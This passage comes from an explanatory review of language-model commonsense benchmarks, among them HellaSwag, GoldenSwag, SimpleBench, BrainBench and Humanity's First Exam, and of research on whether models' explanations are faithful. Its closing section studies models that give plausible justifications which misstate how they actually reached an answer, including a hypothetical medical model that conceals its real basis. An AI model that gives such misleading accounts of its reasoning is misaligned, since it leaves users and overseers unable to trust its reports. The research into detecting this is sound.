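| is playing the bucket on top of a soap | −4.9 | −5.0 |

The model picks the hose, a sensible next step, and is marked wrong. When Chizhov and colleagues also accepted the endings that Claude considered equally good, every model's score rose. The two nonsensical endings make the question easier, because a model can reject them without reading the prompt and then has only two endings to choose from instead of four.

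Longer endings in HellaSwag also tend to get better scores, even after averaging over length. A small Llama model from Meta was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest, but only 59% when a wrong ending was longest.

### Removing the prompt

Chizhov and colleagues also tested models without the prompt, leaving only the endings and, in many video questions, the words that begin the final sentence. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The results were similar when they replaced the prompt with "Lorem ipsum", a Latin filler text. Memorised answers can't be the main reason the choices stayed the same, because the models often repeated their wrong choices too. All ten models in one comparison answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without a prompt.

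Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag does not accurately measure common sense, but the 68% agreement rate makes the prompt look less important than it was. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 87% with the prompt and 65% without it. Any model with those two scores must answer at least 52% of the questions correctly both times, so much of the agreement is unavoidable. Across the models and scoring methods tested, the prompt added between 7 and 36 points. The scores without it are still far too high for a test of predicting what happens next, but most of the models clearly used the prompt.

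To make a better test, they removed questions with any of these faults:

- Claude found the prompt or correct ending nonsensical or ungrammatical, or found grammar errors in the wrong endings.
- Claude disagreed with the key, found another ending equally good, found no sensible ending, or refused to assess the question on ethical grounds.
- The endings differed too much in length.
- At least seven of the ten models answered correctly without the prompt.

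The 1,525 questions that remained, about 15% of the original set, form GoldenSwag. Larger models scored higher on it than on HellaSwag, and smaller models scored lower. Without the prompt, the smaller models scored below chance. This is partly a result of the method rather than evidence of its success, because Chizhov and colleagues had removed the questions that these same models could answer without a prompt.

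GoldenSwag also covers different material from HellaSwag. Since 95.7% of HellaSwag's video questions had ungrammatical prompts, at most about 140 of them can remain after cleaning. At least nine in ten GoldenSwag questions must therefore be about following WikiHow instructions rather than what people do in videos, compared with about two thirds in HellaSwag.

### When people disagree about the answer

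Correcting the answer key assumes that a correct answer exists. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting question this in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They had 2,046 people judge 50 statements each from the set of 4,407, so about 23 people rated each statement. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 agreed.

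One measure of how far a statement is common sense combines two numbers, consensus and awareness. Consensus is 0% when people split evenly and 100% when they all agree. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. The score is the square root of their product (the geometric mean). For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed, for a consensus of 73%, and 21 expected others to agree, for an awareness of 95%. The score is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%.

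The correlation between statement scores from two random halves of the participants was only 0.60. This is partly because each half had only about a dozen people per statement, so a few unusual participants could change a score considerably. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard correction for halving the sample, would raise the correlation to 0.75, which still leaves room for real disagreement.

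Nguyen, Watts and Whiting also scored each person and each of 35 models on how often they agreed with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's answer. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of the people. But 25 models fell below the human median, and Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third of people. Google's Flan-T5-XXL did about as well as GPT-4, though it probably trained on far less text. Many of these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method, which compares a model with the whole range of human scores instead of a single baseline.

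The choice of statements also affects the result. Raters classified 2,805 of them as opinions, including "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". Nearly all the models did significantly better when the test was limited to statements of fact or statements about the physical world, and people also agreed more about these. The disagreement is therefore a serious problem for questions about social life and proverbs, but a smaller one for facts about the physical world, such as whether an elephant fits in a fridge.

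### What a wrong answer means

Even when people agree on the answer, a mistake doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge or reasoning. CommonsenseQA is supposed to test knowledge, but Lian and colleagues point out that some of its questions also require reasoning. One question is "Where do all animals live?", and the options are the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. Some animals live in meadows and zoos, so to reject those options a model has to account for the word "all" and identify animals that live elsewhere.

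Their system, ReComSBench, estimates how much reasoning each question needs:

1. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, writes several chains of reasoning for the question.
2. The system keeps the chain that reaches the right answer with the fewest separate facts.
3. It removes the facts that the question already contains and counts the rest. A higher count means a harder question.

On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 answered 84.1% of the easiest third of the questions correctly but only 59.3% of the hardest third. Gemma 2, a Google model, showed a similar drop, from 87.3% to 67.7%, which suggests that the counts don't simply reflect the weaknesses of Llama 3.1, the model that produced them.

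Lian and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 the facts from the chosen chain along with the question. Its overall accuracy rose from 73.2% to 83.8%, and the gap between easy and hard questions shrank from 24.8 points to 6.9. They treat the new score as a measure of knowledge separate from reasoning. However, the facts come from a chain that reached the right answer, and some nearly state that answer. One fact for the question about animals is that the surface of the earth meets the conditions for a universal habitat. The experiment shows that hard questions require extra steps, but it doesn't cleanly separate missing knowledge from poor reasoning.

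### Whether scores predict anything else

A flawed test can still be useful if its scores predict how models do on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this with 23 models from six families. They ran each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, and on a reworked version of each test. The reworked versions of WinoGrande (WinoWhat) and PIQA paraphrase the original questions, while those of HellaSwag (GoldenSwag) and Social IQa leave out the faulty ones. They also ran three control tests, one each on grammar, mathematics and logic, and advanced science.

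Gevers and Daelemans compared these scores with scores on eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. They measured the correlation between the model rankings, then used five of the six model families to build a formula that predicts a model's score on a task, and applied it to the sixth. One version of the formula used only the model's size and control scores, and others added the commonsense scores. The last column shows whether the formula with commonsense scores predicted scores on the task better than assuming an average score for every model.

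| Task | What the model must work out | Questions | Useful prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | about 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | How actions change physical objects | about 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 | Yes, but weaker |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies | about 121 | On one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | about 64 | On one of two measures |
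| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | Yes, on the one usable measure |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a speaker uses | about 100 | No |

Adding commonsense scores to the formula greatly improved its predictions for the top two tasks. The formula's R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. It rose from −0.28 to 0.48 for False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two tasks are the most like the benchmarks, because in both the model picks the option that fits a described situation. The other tasks depend more on what a speaker means.

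The benchmarks were little help in choosing a model. A model's rank among the 23 differed between a benchmark and a task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the order were random. A benchmark's subject did not indicate which tasks it would predict either. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own area, such as social or physical reasoning, than with tasks from other areas.

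The correlations may also reflect general ability rather than common sense. Stronger models tend to do better on everything, and scores on the control test of mathematics and logic also predicted scores on False Beliefs. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and control scores, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models, this analysis could easily miss a real effect.

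### Why better questions did not give better predictions

Removing faulty questions or correcting wrong answer keys can change every model's score without changing their ranking, if the errors had lowered all the scores by about the same amount. This is largely what happened with the reworked versions of HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, which ranked the models much like the originals and predicted performance on the tasks about equally well.

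WinoWhat did change the ranking, but its scores were no better as predictors. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88, while WinoWhat's was 0.35. Paraphrasing a question may remove a clue, but it can also change which abilities the question requires. A cleaner test is still useful for measuring how often a model is right, since that measurement depends on sound questions and a sound answer key.

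The weak predictions may have causes other than the benchmarks. CEI has only 31 questions, so a model that is right half the time could score anywhere from about 32% to 68% by luck, and no benchmark could predict that variation. Small size can't explain everything, since the formula failed on SARC7, which has about as many questions as TRIP. The eight tasks are short multiple-choice tests, not samples of real use. The 23 models date from 2022 to 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

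## How far later models closed the gap

GPT-3 did far better than GPT-2 on the Winograd questions, but critics soon found other questions that it got badly wrong. In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a collection of its errors in MIT Technology Review. One prompt described someone pouring a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Observers disagreed about whether larger models would stop making such errors.

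### The bet on larger models

Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022) gives the case for expecting later models to close the gap. In it, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a cycle. A company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these tasks require true intelligence. A year or two later, a larger model of much the same design does them easily, and the critics move on to slightly harder tasks.

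Alexander had just made a three-year bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought that programs such as the image generator DALL-E failed because they had no internal model of the world. Alexander's main evidence was the record of language models. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 the exact prompts that earlier models had failed, and a similar prompt for each in case OpenAI had corrected the published examples by hand.

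| Prompt | Earlier model | Newer GPT-3 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, plus one | Five (GPT-2) | Three |
| Where keys left in a pub are after the owner goes home | In a little tower in England (GPT-2) | In the owner's purse |
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | The drinker dies (GPT-3) | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
| Moving a dining table that is wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3) | Take the legs off the table |
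| A lawyer whose suit is stained but whose bathing suit is clean | Wear the bathing suit to court (GPT-3) | Wear it to court and explain why |

By Alexander's count, the newer model got right between five and seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 had failed. He thought some of the remaining errors were reasonable. For example, the model described a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, as fluent in Spanish, but Americans seldom tell each other in English that they speak English. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English, so the original error came from reporting bias and not from missing knowledge.

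Alexander accepts that none of this proves Marcus wrong that the models lack a kind of intelligence, but he argues that Marcus's examples can't be evidence for this if the next model gets them right. He overstates this slightly when he writes that every failure gets corrected within a year or two, since his own count includes prompts that the newer model still failed.

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022). He agreed that many of the examples no longer produced failures, and that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given prompt right. But he and Davis had meant the examples to illustrate general problems, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. Marcus argued that those problems remained because the systems still had no model of the world, only more text in which to find patterns. New failures were easy to find.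 Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died the day before, asked when the cow would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born.

Marcus also reports a flaw that Davis noticed in Alexander's method. Alexander reran only prompts that the earlier model had failed, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. Suppose an old and a new model each get a random 60 of 100 prompts right. The new model will get about 24 of the old model's 40 failures right, which looks like a large improvement. It will also fail about 24 of the 60 prompts that the old model got right, but a tester who reruns only the failures never sees those. When Davis reran the whole set from the Technology Review article, he found a much smaller improvement and some prompts on which the newer model did worse.

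Alexander predicts that a particular mistake won't last, and Marcus predicts that a determined critic can always find another. Both would be right about a model that fails 1% of easy questions. Marcus offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures within a day. Other researchers later found that GPT-4 failed a very simple question about sisters, so he would probably have won, but that would have shown very little about how often GPT-4 failed.

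OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed Marcus more. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) cites its results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each environment's rules as logical statements in its own shorthand. Marcus finds this vindicating because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world.

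Alexander could claim the same result if the ability came mainly from scale. Outsiders can't tell whether it did because, as Marcus complains, they know little about how the system works. Since GPT-3, many models have also learned to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a higher score no longer shows what scale alone can do. Marcus says the key question about GPT-6 Astra's world models is how robust they are, which is a different complaint from saying that a model has none.

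### Three meanings of "deficit"

A model that gets an everyday question wrong may have any of three problems, and the dispute often ran them together.

| Deficit | What is wrong | How a tester can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't have the fact | It can't give the fact when asked directly |
| Unapplied knowledge | The model has the fact but doesn't use it where it is needed | It gives the fact when asked, but gets the problem wrong every time |
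| Unreliable application | The model uses the fact only some of the time | Its answer changes when the tester repeats the question or alters a detail |

GPT-2 probably lacked the relevant knowledge when it wrote that someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. The models that generated plans to move water with a slotted spoon failed to apply knowledge they had, since they could often explain the problem when Wu and colleagues asked about it separately.

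Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions every time. A model that scores 80% may always get four fifths of the questions right and always get the rest wrong, or it may have an 80% chance of getting each one right. In the first case, the model has definite gaps, which a user could learn to avoid. In the second, it can answer every question on the test, but a user can't fully trust it on any of them.

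### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of reasoning about space, time and social situations, with some trick questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SimpleBench* page that the test has 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question. The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions.

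| Model | Score | Distance from chance to the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 41.7% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google, November 2025) | 76.4% | 89% |
| Claude Fable (Anthropic, mid-2026) | 81.9% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, later in 2026) | 86.6% | 104% |

According to the introduction on SimpleBench's site, people outperform every model tested, including the best one, Claude Fable. But the website Tabbit reports a score for Claude Fable 5.1, taken from the public leaderboard, that is above the human baseline.

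Both models scored close to the human baseline. Claude Fable was 1.8 points behind people, or about four questions, and its successor is 2.9 points ahead, or about six. With only 213 questions, the choice of questions alone could move a score of 86.6% by four or five points in either direction, and the human figure is even less certain. The best models now probably do about as well on this test as an ordinary person, whereas o1-preview was 42 points behind.

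The standard prompt may help the models by describing them as experts at reasoning who "always pick the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on a test with trick questions. People asking everyday questions don't normally warn that the obvious answer may be wrong.

### Wrong every time, or only sometimes

*BrainBench*, from March 2026, gives no such hint. One of its questions is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency just across the street. Another is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The benchmark has 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered them, and another language model graded the answers.

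*BrainBench* reports each model's accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, and its consistency, the share of questions it gets right on every attempt. High consistency is harder to achieve with ten attempts than with three. The paper lists ten attempts per question, but it also counts 300 responses to the 100 questions, or three each, and the published percentages fit three attempts.

With three attempts, the two figures also limit how many questions a model can have failed every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, gave 241 right answers out of 300. It got 74 questions right on all three attempts, which accounts for 222 of them. The other 19 right answers came from the remaining 26 questions, and a question with mixed results supplies one or two. Between 10 and 19 questions therefore had mixed results, and the model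 got the other 7 to 16 wrong every time. The same calculation for three more models gives:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Questions wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 7 to 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 0 to 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 14 to 25 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 29 to 52 |

The best model had both problems, failing some questions every time and others only sometimes. Average accuracy alone does not distinguish these two kinds of failure. Haiku was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less consistent, which suggests that more of its errors came from applying knowledge unreliably.

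Extended thinking raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about three points and lowered some category scores. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on naive physics, although that is only four of 15 answers (five questions with three attempts each). *BrainBench* suggests that extended thinking can lead a model to abandon a correct first answer. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score by 2.6 points, so English wording was not the main cause of the errors.

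All eight models failed three of the questions on every attempt. The models may share a weakness, but some of these questions may have debatable answers, and *BrainBench* has no formal human baseline to rule that out. Its questions also target errors that models were already known to make, so Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80% doesn't estimate how often it was right about everyday matters. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

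### How many sisters Alice's brother has

GPT-4 failed a two-sentence question that says how many brothers and how many sisters Alice has, then asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has two sisters, the answer is three, however many brothers she has, because Alice is also her brother's sister.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 four versions of a problem, 60 times each. The versions differed only in their numbers, all of which were seven or less. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Its average was 48%, but a model with a steady 48% chance of success would essentially never fail 60 times in a row, so GPT-4's success must have depended on the numbers.

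Three control questions began in the same way but ended differently:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have?
- How many siblings does Alice have?
- How many girls are there in total?

Models that almost always failed the original question did well on these questions. They could read the numbers, add them, and count Alice as a girl, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. GPT-4 had the necessary knowledge but applied it with one set of numbers and not another.

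This unreliability differs from the kind *BrainBench* measured. A user who asks GPT-4 the same version several times gets the same wrong answer nearly every time, so taking the most common answer doesn't help. Only changing the numbers reveals that the model can solve the problem. Weaker models occasionally reached the right number through mistakes that cancelled out, and Nezhurina and colleagues marked those answers wrong after reading them. Wrong answers often came with a confident and persuasive explanation.

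Reasoning models did better but remained uneven. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem about male and female friends, which was less likely to have been in their training data. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, averaged 59% on it, although it scored 80% on a much harder high-school mathematics competition. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94% on a standard mathematics test but 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less from version to version and averaged more than 70% across this problem and two harder ones.

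Some later models may score well because they saw the question in training. Nezhurina and colleagues published the original question in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, solved it almost every time but did badly on an unpublished version that mentions both Alice and Bob. The team then trained a small Llama model on examples of the original question, and it showed the same pattern. Leaked questions could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't prove that they do, and Anthropic would have had only a few weeks to train on the question before the release.

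These models are all old now, but the method is still useful because a tester can write new versions of a question faster than anyone can train on them.

### Passing once and passing every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) combines repeated attempts with altered questions. It gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, in 136 families of four close variants. In one family, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

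The exam uses two measures. The first, pass@4, counts a success if at least one of four tries is right. The second, pass^4, counts a success only if all four are right. If a model has a chance p of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

pass^4 = p⁴

| Chance of success on one try | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41.0% |
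| 97% | 100.0% | 88.5% |

A model that answers each question correctly half the time scores near 100% on the first measure and near 0% on the second. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the error comes from applying knowledge unreliably. If a model always got the same 90% of the questions right and the other 10% wrong, it would score 90% on both measures.

The family versions of these measures also cover the variants. Suppose a model always solves three of the four prompts in a family and solves the fourth 60% of the time. Its average accuracy on a single try is 90%. If it tries each prompt once, it is certain to get at least one right and has a 60% chance of getting all four right.

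The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

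Much of the fall from about 97% to 85.8% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model with a steady 97% chance of success on each try gets all four right 88.5% of the time, as would a careful person who slips on 3% of easy questions. The stricter measure doesn't reveal a weakness separate from the 3% error rate, but it still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model to work alone, because small error rates add up over many steps.

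The best models' perfect scores on family pass@4 show only that they could solve at least one variant in every family. A model that always fails one variant, as GPT-4 did with one set of numbers for Alice's family, can still pass the family by solving another.

The prompts are also not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started from embarrassing errors that people had shared on social media and wrote new prompts of the same kinds. They kept a prompt as the seed for a family only if it was simple and familiar, a wrong answer was shocking, and at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. This makes the exam good at finding failures but a poor measure of how often they occur in ordinary use.

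The exam provides little evidence about common sense. Only 16 of its 544 prompts, or about 3%, belong to the category for commonsense and physical reasoning, and another eight test causes and hypothetical situations. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Everyday knowledge would not have helped a model that misread the colour of a letter on a neon sign. Longer reasoning also helped much less with the visual prompts than with text and symbols, as one would expect if the model had misread the picture before it started to reason.

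### Drawing conclusions from a picture

Some questions about pictures do require common sense. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (Elorian, 2026) presents a test that Elorian, an AI company, built with Scale AI. Its 288 questions about images and 234 about short videos cover what a scene implies without showing it. One photograph shows people around a small aircraft in a hangar, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew preparing it. The answer is crew, because the aircraft's access panels are open.

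Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts only if it meets every point on a list of requirements that people wrote. These were the results for people and for the best model at publication, GPT-6 Astra:

| Type of question | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What happened before, or will happen next | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| What fits, what is in reach, what someone can see | 94.9% | 53.6% |
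| Intentions, attention and social roles | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and rules that the scene implies | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| **All questions** | **93.1%** | **53.6%** |

A gap of almost 40 points is much larger than any the best models now show on SimpleBench. Part of the difference probably comes from the format, since SimpleBench includes the right answer among six options. Strict marking may also count near misses as failures. One question about a painting of a mountain road asks from which side of the frame a traveller with two dogs entered. The right answer is the bottom edge, but three leading models answered the lower left.

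In each of the six examples Elorian published, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. Unreliable application would have produced a mix of right and wrong answers. Elorian may have picked these examples because the models failed so uniformly, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are in the rest of the test.

It is also unclear whether the models failed to recognize what was in the images or failed to draw the right inference from it. A model that calls the people in the hangar visitors may have missed the open panels, or it may have detected them without inferring that the people were crew. Describing the panels in words and asking again would help to distinguish these cases. If the model then answered "crew", the error would lie in its image recognition, not its commonsense reasoning.

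Newer models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% on the test and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, while OpenAI's Sol models rose from 31.2% with GPT-6 to 46.6% with GPT-6.1.

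## Whether missing common sense could explain unfaithful justifications

If we ask a model why it called the crew in the hangar "visitors", it will give a reason that may sound sensible but may not describe how it arrived at that word. One suggested cause of such mismatches is that models lack common sense.

### Plausible, faithful and consistent

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that researchers had often confused. A justification is plausible if people find it convincing as support for the answer, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached the answer. Sun (2026) still uses this distinction in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warning that a readable and persuasive explanation can differ from the model's decision process.

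Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its justification lists white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, which reassures the doctor, but the prediction depends on the day of the week of the appointment. This justification is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful one would have listed the day of the week, and the doctor would have found it implausible and known to ignore the prediction.

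Consistency is a property of two or more justifications taken together. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that answers that a picture contains an animal because there is a dog, and that the same picture does not contain a Husky because there is no dog. These justifications contradict each other, but both could be faithful if the model detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. The imagined medical model could cite blood counts every time, and so be consistent, without ever being faithful.

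Plausibility and faithfulness may still tend to go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models with more plausible justifications also scored higher on a measure of faithfulness based on the models' internal activity. But the sample was small, and a user can't tell from a correlation across models which of one model's justifications to trust.

### True and false reasons

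Much of the research on faithfulness uses *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, with reasons that crowd workers wrote for the correct labels. A pair is labelled "entailment" if the second sentence is true given the first, "contradiction" if it is false, and "neutral" if it could be either. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the worker's reason is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Most of the reasons depend on everyday knowledge like this.

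Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, tested WT5, a version of Google's T5 trained to give a reason with each answer. Given a sentence about a man riding a dirt bike in the desert, WT5 labelled "A man is on a motorbike" an entailment, with the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike. But it labelled "The man is riding a motorbike" a contradiction of the same sentence, with the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

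The text of a reason can show whether it is true, but not whether it is faithful. This table gives an invented history for each combination:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **True reason: "A dirt bike is a motorbike"** | The model has stored this fact and answers "entailment" because of it. | The model answers "entailment" because the two sentences share several words. The fact plays no part. |
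| **False reason: "A dirt bike is not a motorbike"** | The model has stored this falsehood and answers "contradiction" because of it. | The model answers "contradiction" because of a word that often goes with that label. The falsehood plays no part. |

A reader who knows about dirt bikes will accept the true reason and reject the false one, whichever column is correct, while a reader who doesn't may find both plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people can't judge faithfulness by reading justifications, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need a justification. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar warning from Camburu that a faithful explanation is different from a correct argument for the answer.

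### Predicting a model from its reasons

People can't judge whether a justification is faithful by reading it, so researchers look for effects of faithfulness, such as simulatability, which is how much a justification helps an observer predict the model's answers. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring simulatability instead of comparing justifications with human-written ones. If the correct answer is A but the model picks B, a justification for A will resemble the human-written one more closely than a justification for B would, even though it doesn't support the model's choice.

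One complication is that a justification can simply give the answer away. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the reason "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" identifies the option "have fun" without explaining it. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human-written reasons in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI reveal the answer, so throwing such reasons out would leave very little to test. They use this procedure instead, with a T5 model as the observer:

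1. The observer predicts the model's answer from the question alone, from the justification alone, and from both together.
2. If the justification alone is enough for a correct prediction, the question goes into the "leaking" group. Otherwise it goes into the "non-leaking" group.
3. In each group, the gain is the observer's accuracy with both texts minus its accuracy with the question alone.
4. The final score is the average of the two gains, with equal weight for each group.

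Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | Questions | Correct from question alone | Correct from both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 76 | 25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −5 points |

Over all 100 questions, the justifications raise the observer's accuracy from 66% to 85%, a gain of 19 points. The adjusted score is only 10 points, because the justifications don't help unless they reveal the answer.

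*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more demanding version, in which the observer must predict the model's answer to a related question. If a model's justification is that a dirt bike is not a motorbike, an observer will expect it to answer "contradiction" when comparing a sentence about a woman parking her dirt bike with one about a woman parking her motorbike. If the model answers "entailment", its justification has misled the observer.

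A high score on the original questions doesn't show that the model used its stated reasons. A model could choose answers by counting shared words and then write the usual human reason for its choice. That reason would still help an observer infer its answer.

### Two necessary conditions

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) looked for a connection inside T5 between its answers and its reasons. They trained the model to produce both together and tested two conditions they consider necessary for faithfulness.

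They call one condition robustness equivalence, meaning that noise in the input should affect the answer and the reason at about the same point. The test works like this:

1. Add random noise to the embeddings of the input words.
2. Count how many answers change, and measure how much the reasons still help another model find the correct answer.
3. Increase the noise and compare the levels at which the answers and the reasons break down.

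On CoS-E, both were stable up to a noise variance of about 15 and had broken down by 20. At 15, T5 still answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and gave a sensible reason. At 20, it no longer gave an answer, and its reason was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

The other condition is feature importance agreement: input words that matter for the answer should also matter for the reason. To test this, Wiegreffe and colleagues took these steps:

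1. Calculate how strongly a tiny change to each input word would affect the answer, and do the same for the reason.
2. Hide the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that matter most for the answer, and retrain the model on the altered questions.
3. Check whether this damages the reasons more than hiding random words does.
4. Repeat the test in the other direction, hiding the words that matter most for the reason and measuring the damage to the answers.

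T5 passed both tests on CoS-E and e-SNLI. But a model that produced its answers and reasons by unrelated processes could pass them too. Enough noise makes a question unreadable, which would ruin any answer and any reason. The words "hamburger" and "friends" matter both for answering the hamburger question and for writing a sensible reason, even if the model does the two separately. Wiegreffe and colleagues say that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) add in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the thresholds for "similar" were loose.

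### Changing the question

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tried to detect unfaithful justifications directly. Their counterfactual test inserts a word or short phrase into a question. If the model's answer changes, the insertion presumably caused the change, so a faithful justification for the new answer should mention the inserted text.

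In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. With the second sentence changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But the model's reason was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

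The team tested four ways of training T5 to give answers and reasons. For each question, they tried up to 16 random insertions and up to 16 from a model trained to find effective ones. These are the shares of questions for which at least one insertion changed the answer without appearing in the reason:

| Dataset | Lowest of the four setups | Highest of the four setups |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 31% | 37% |
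| ComVE | 43% | 52% |
| CoS-E | 49% | 59% |

Atanasova and colleagues point out that these figures don't estimate how often the models' justifications were unfaithful. A question counts if just one of up to 32 insertions succeeds, so more attempts would raise the figures. An insertion can also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the question. The team expected this to be rare but did not check.

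They also built new questions from the justifications. Suppose the model picks a ComVE statement about putting an elephant into a fridge as the nonsensical one, because an elephant is much bigger than a fridge. The test replaces the sensible statement with this reason and asks again. If the model now picks the reason as nonsensical, the reason was not enough to produce the original answer, and the test counts it as unfaithful. This happened for 23% to 40% of the ComVE questions. On e-SNLI the figure was 8% to 10%, but the team could build new questions for fewer than half of the e-SNLI originals.

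Researchers still use the counterfactual test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each question.

### Why a pass is not proof

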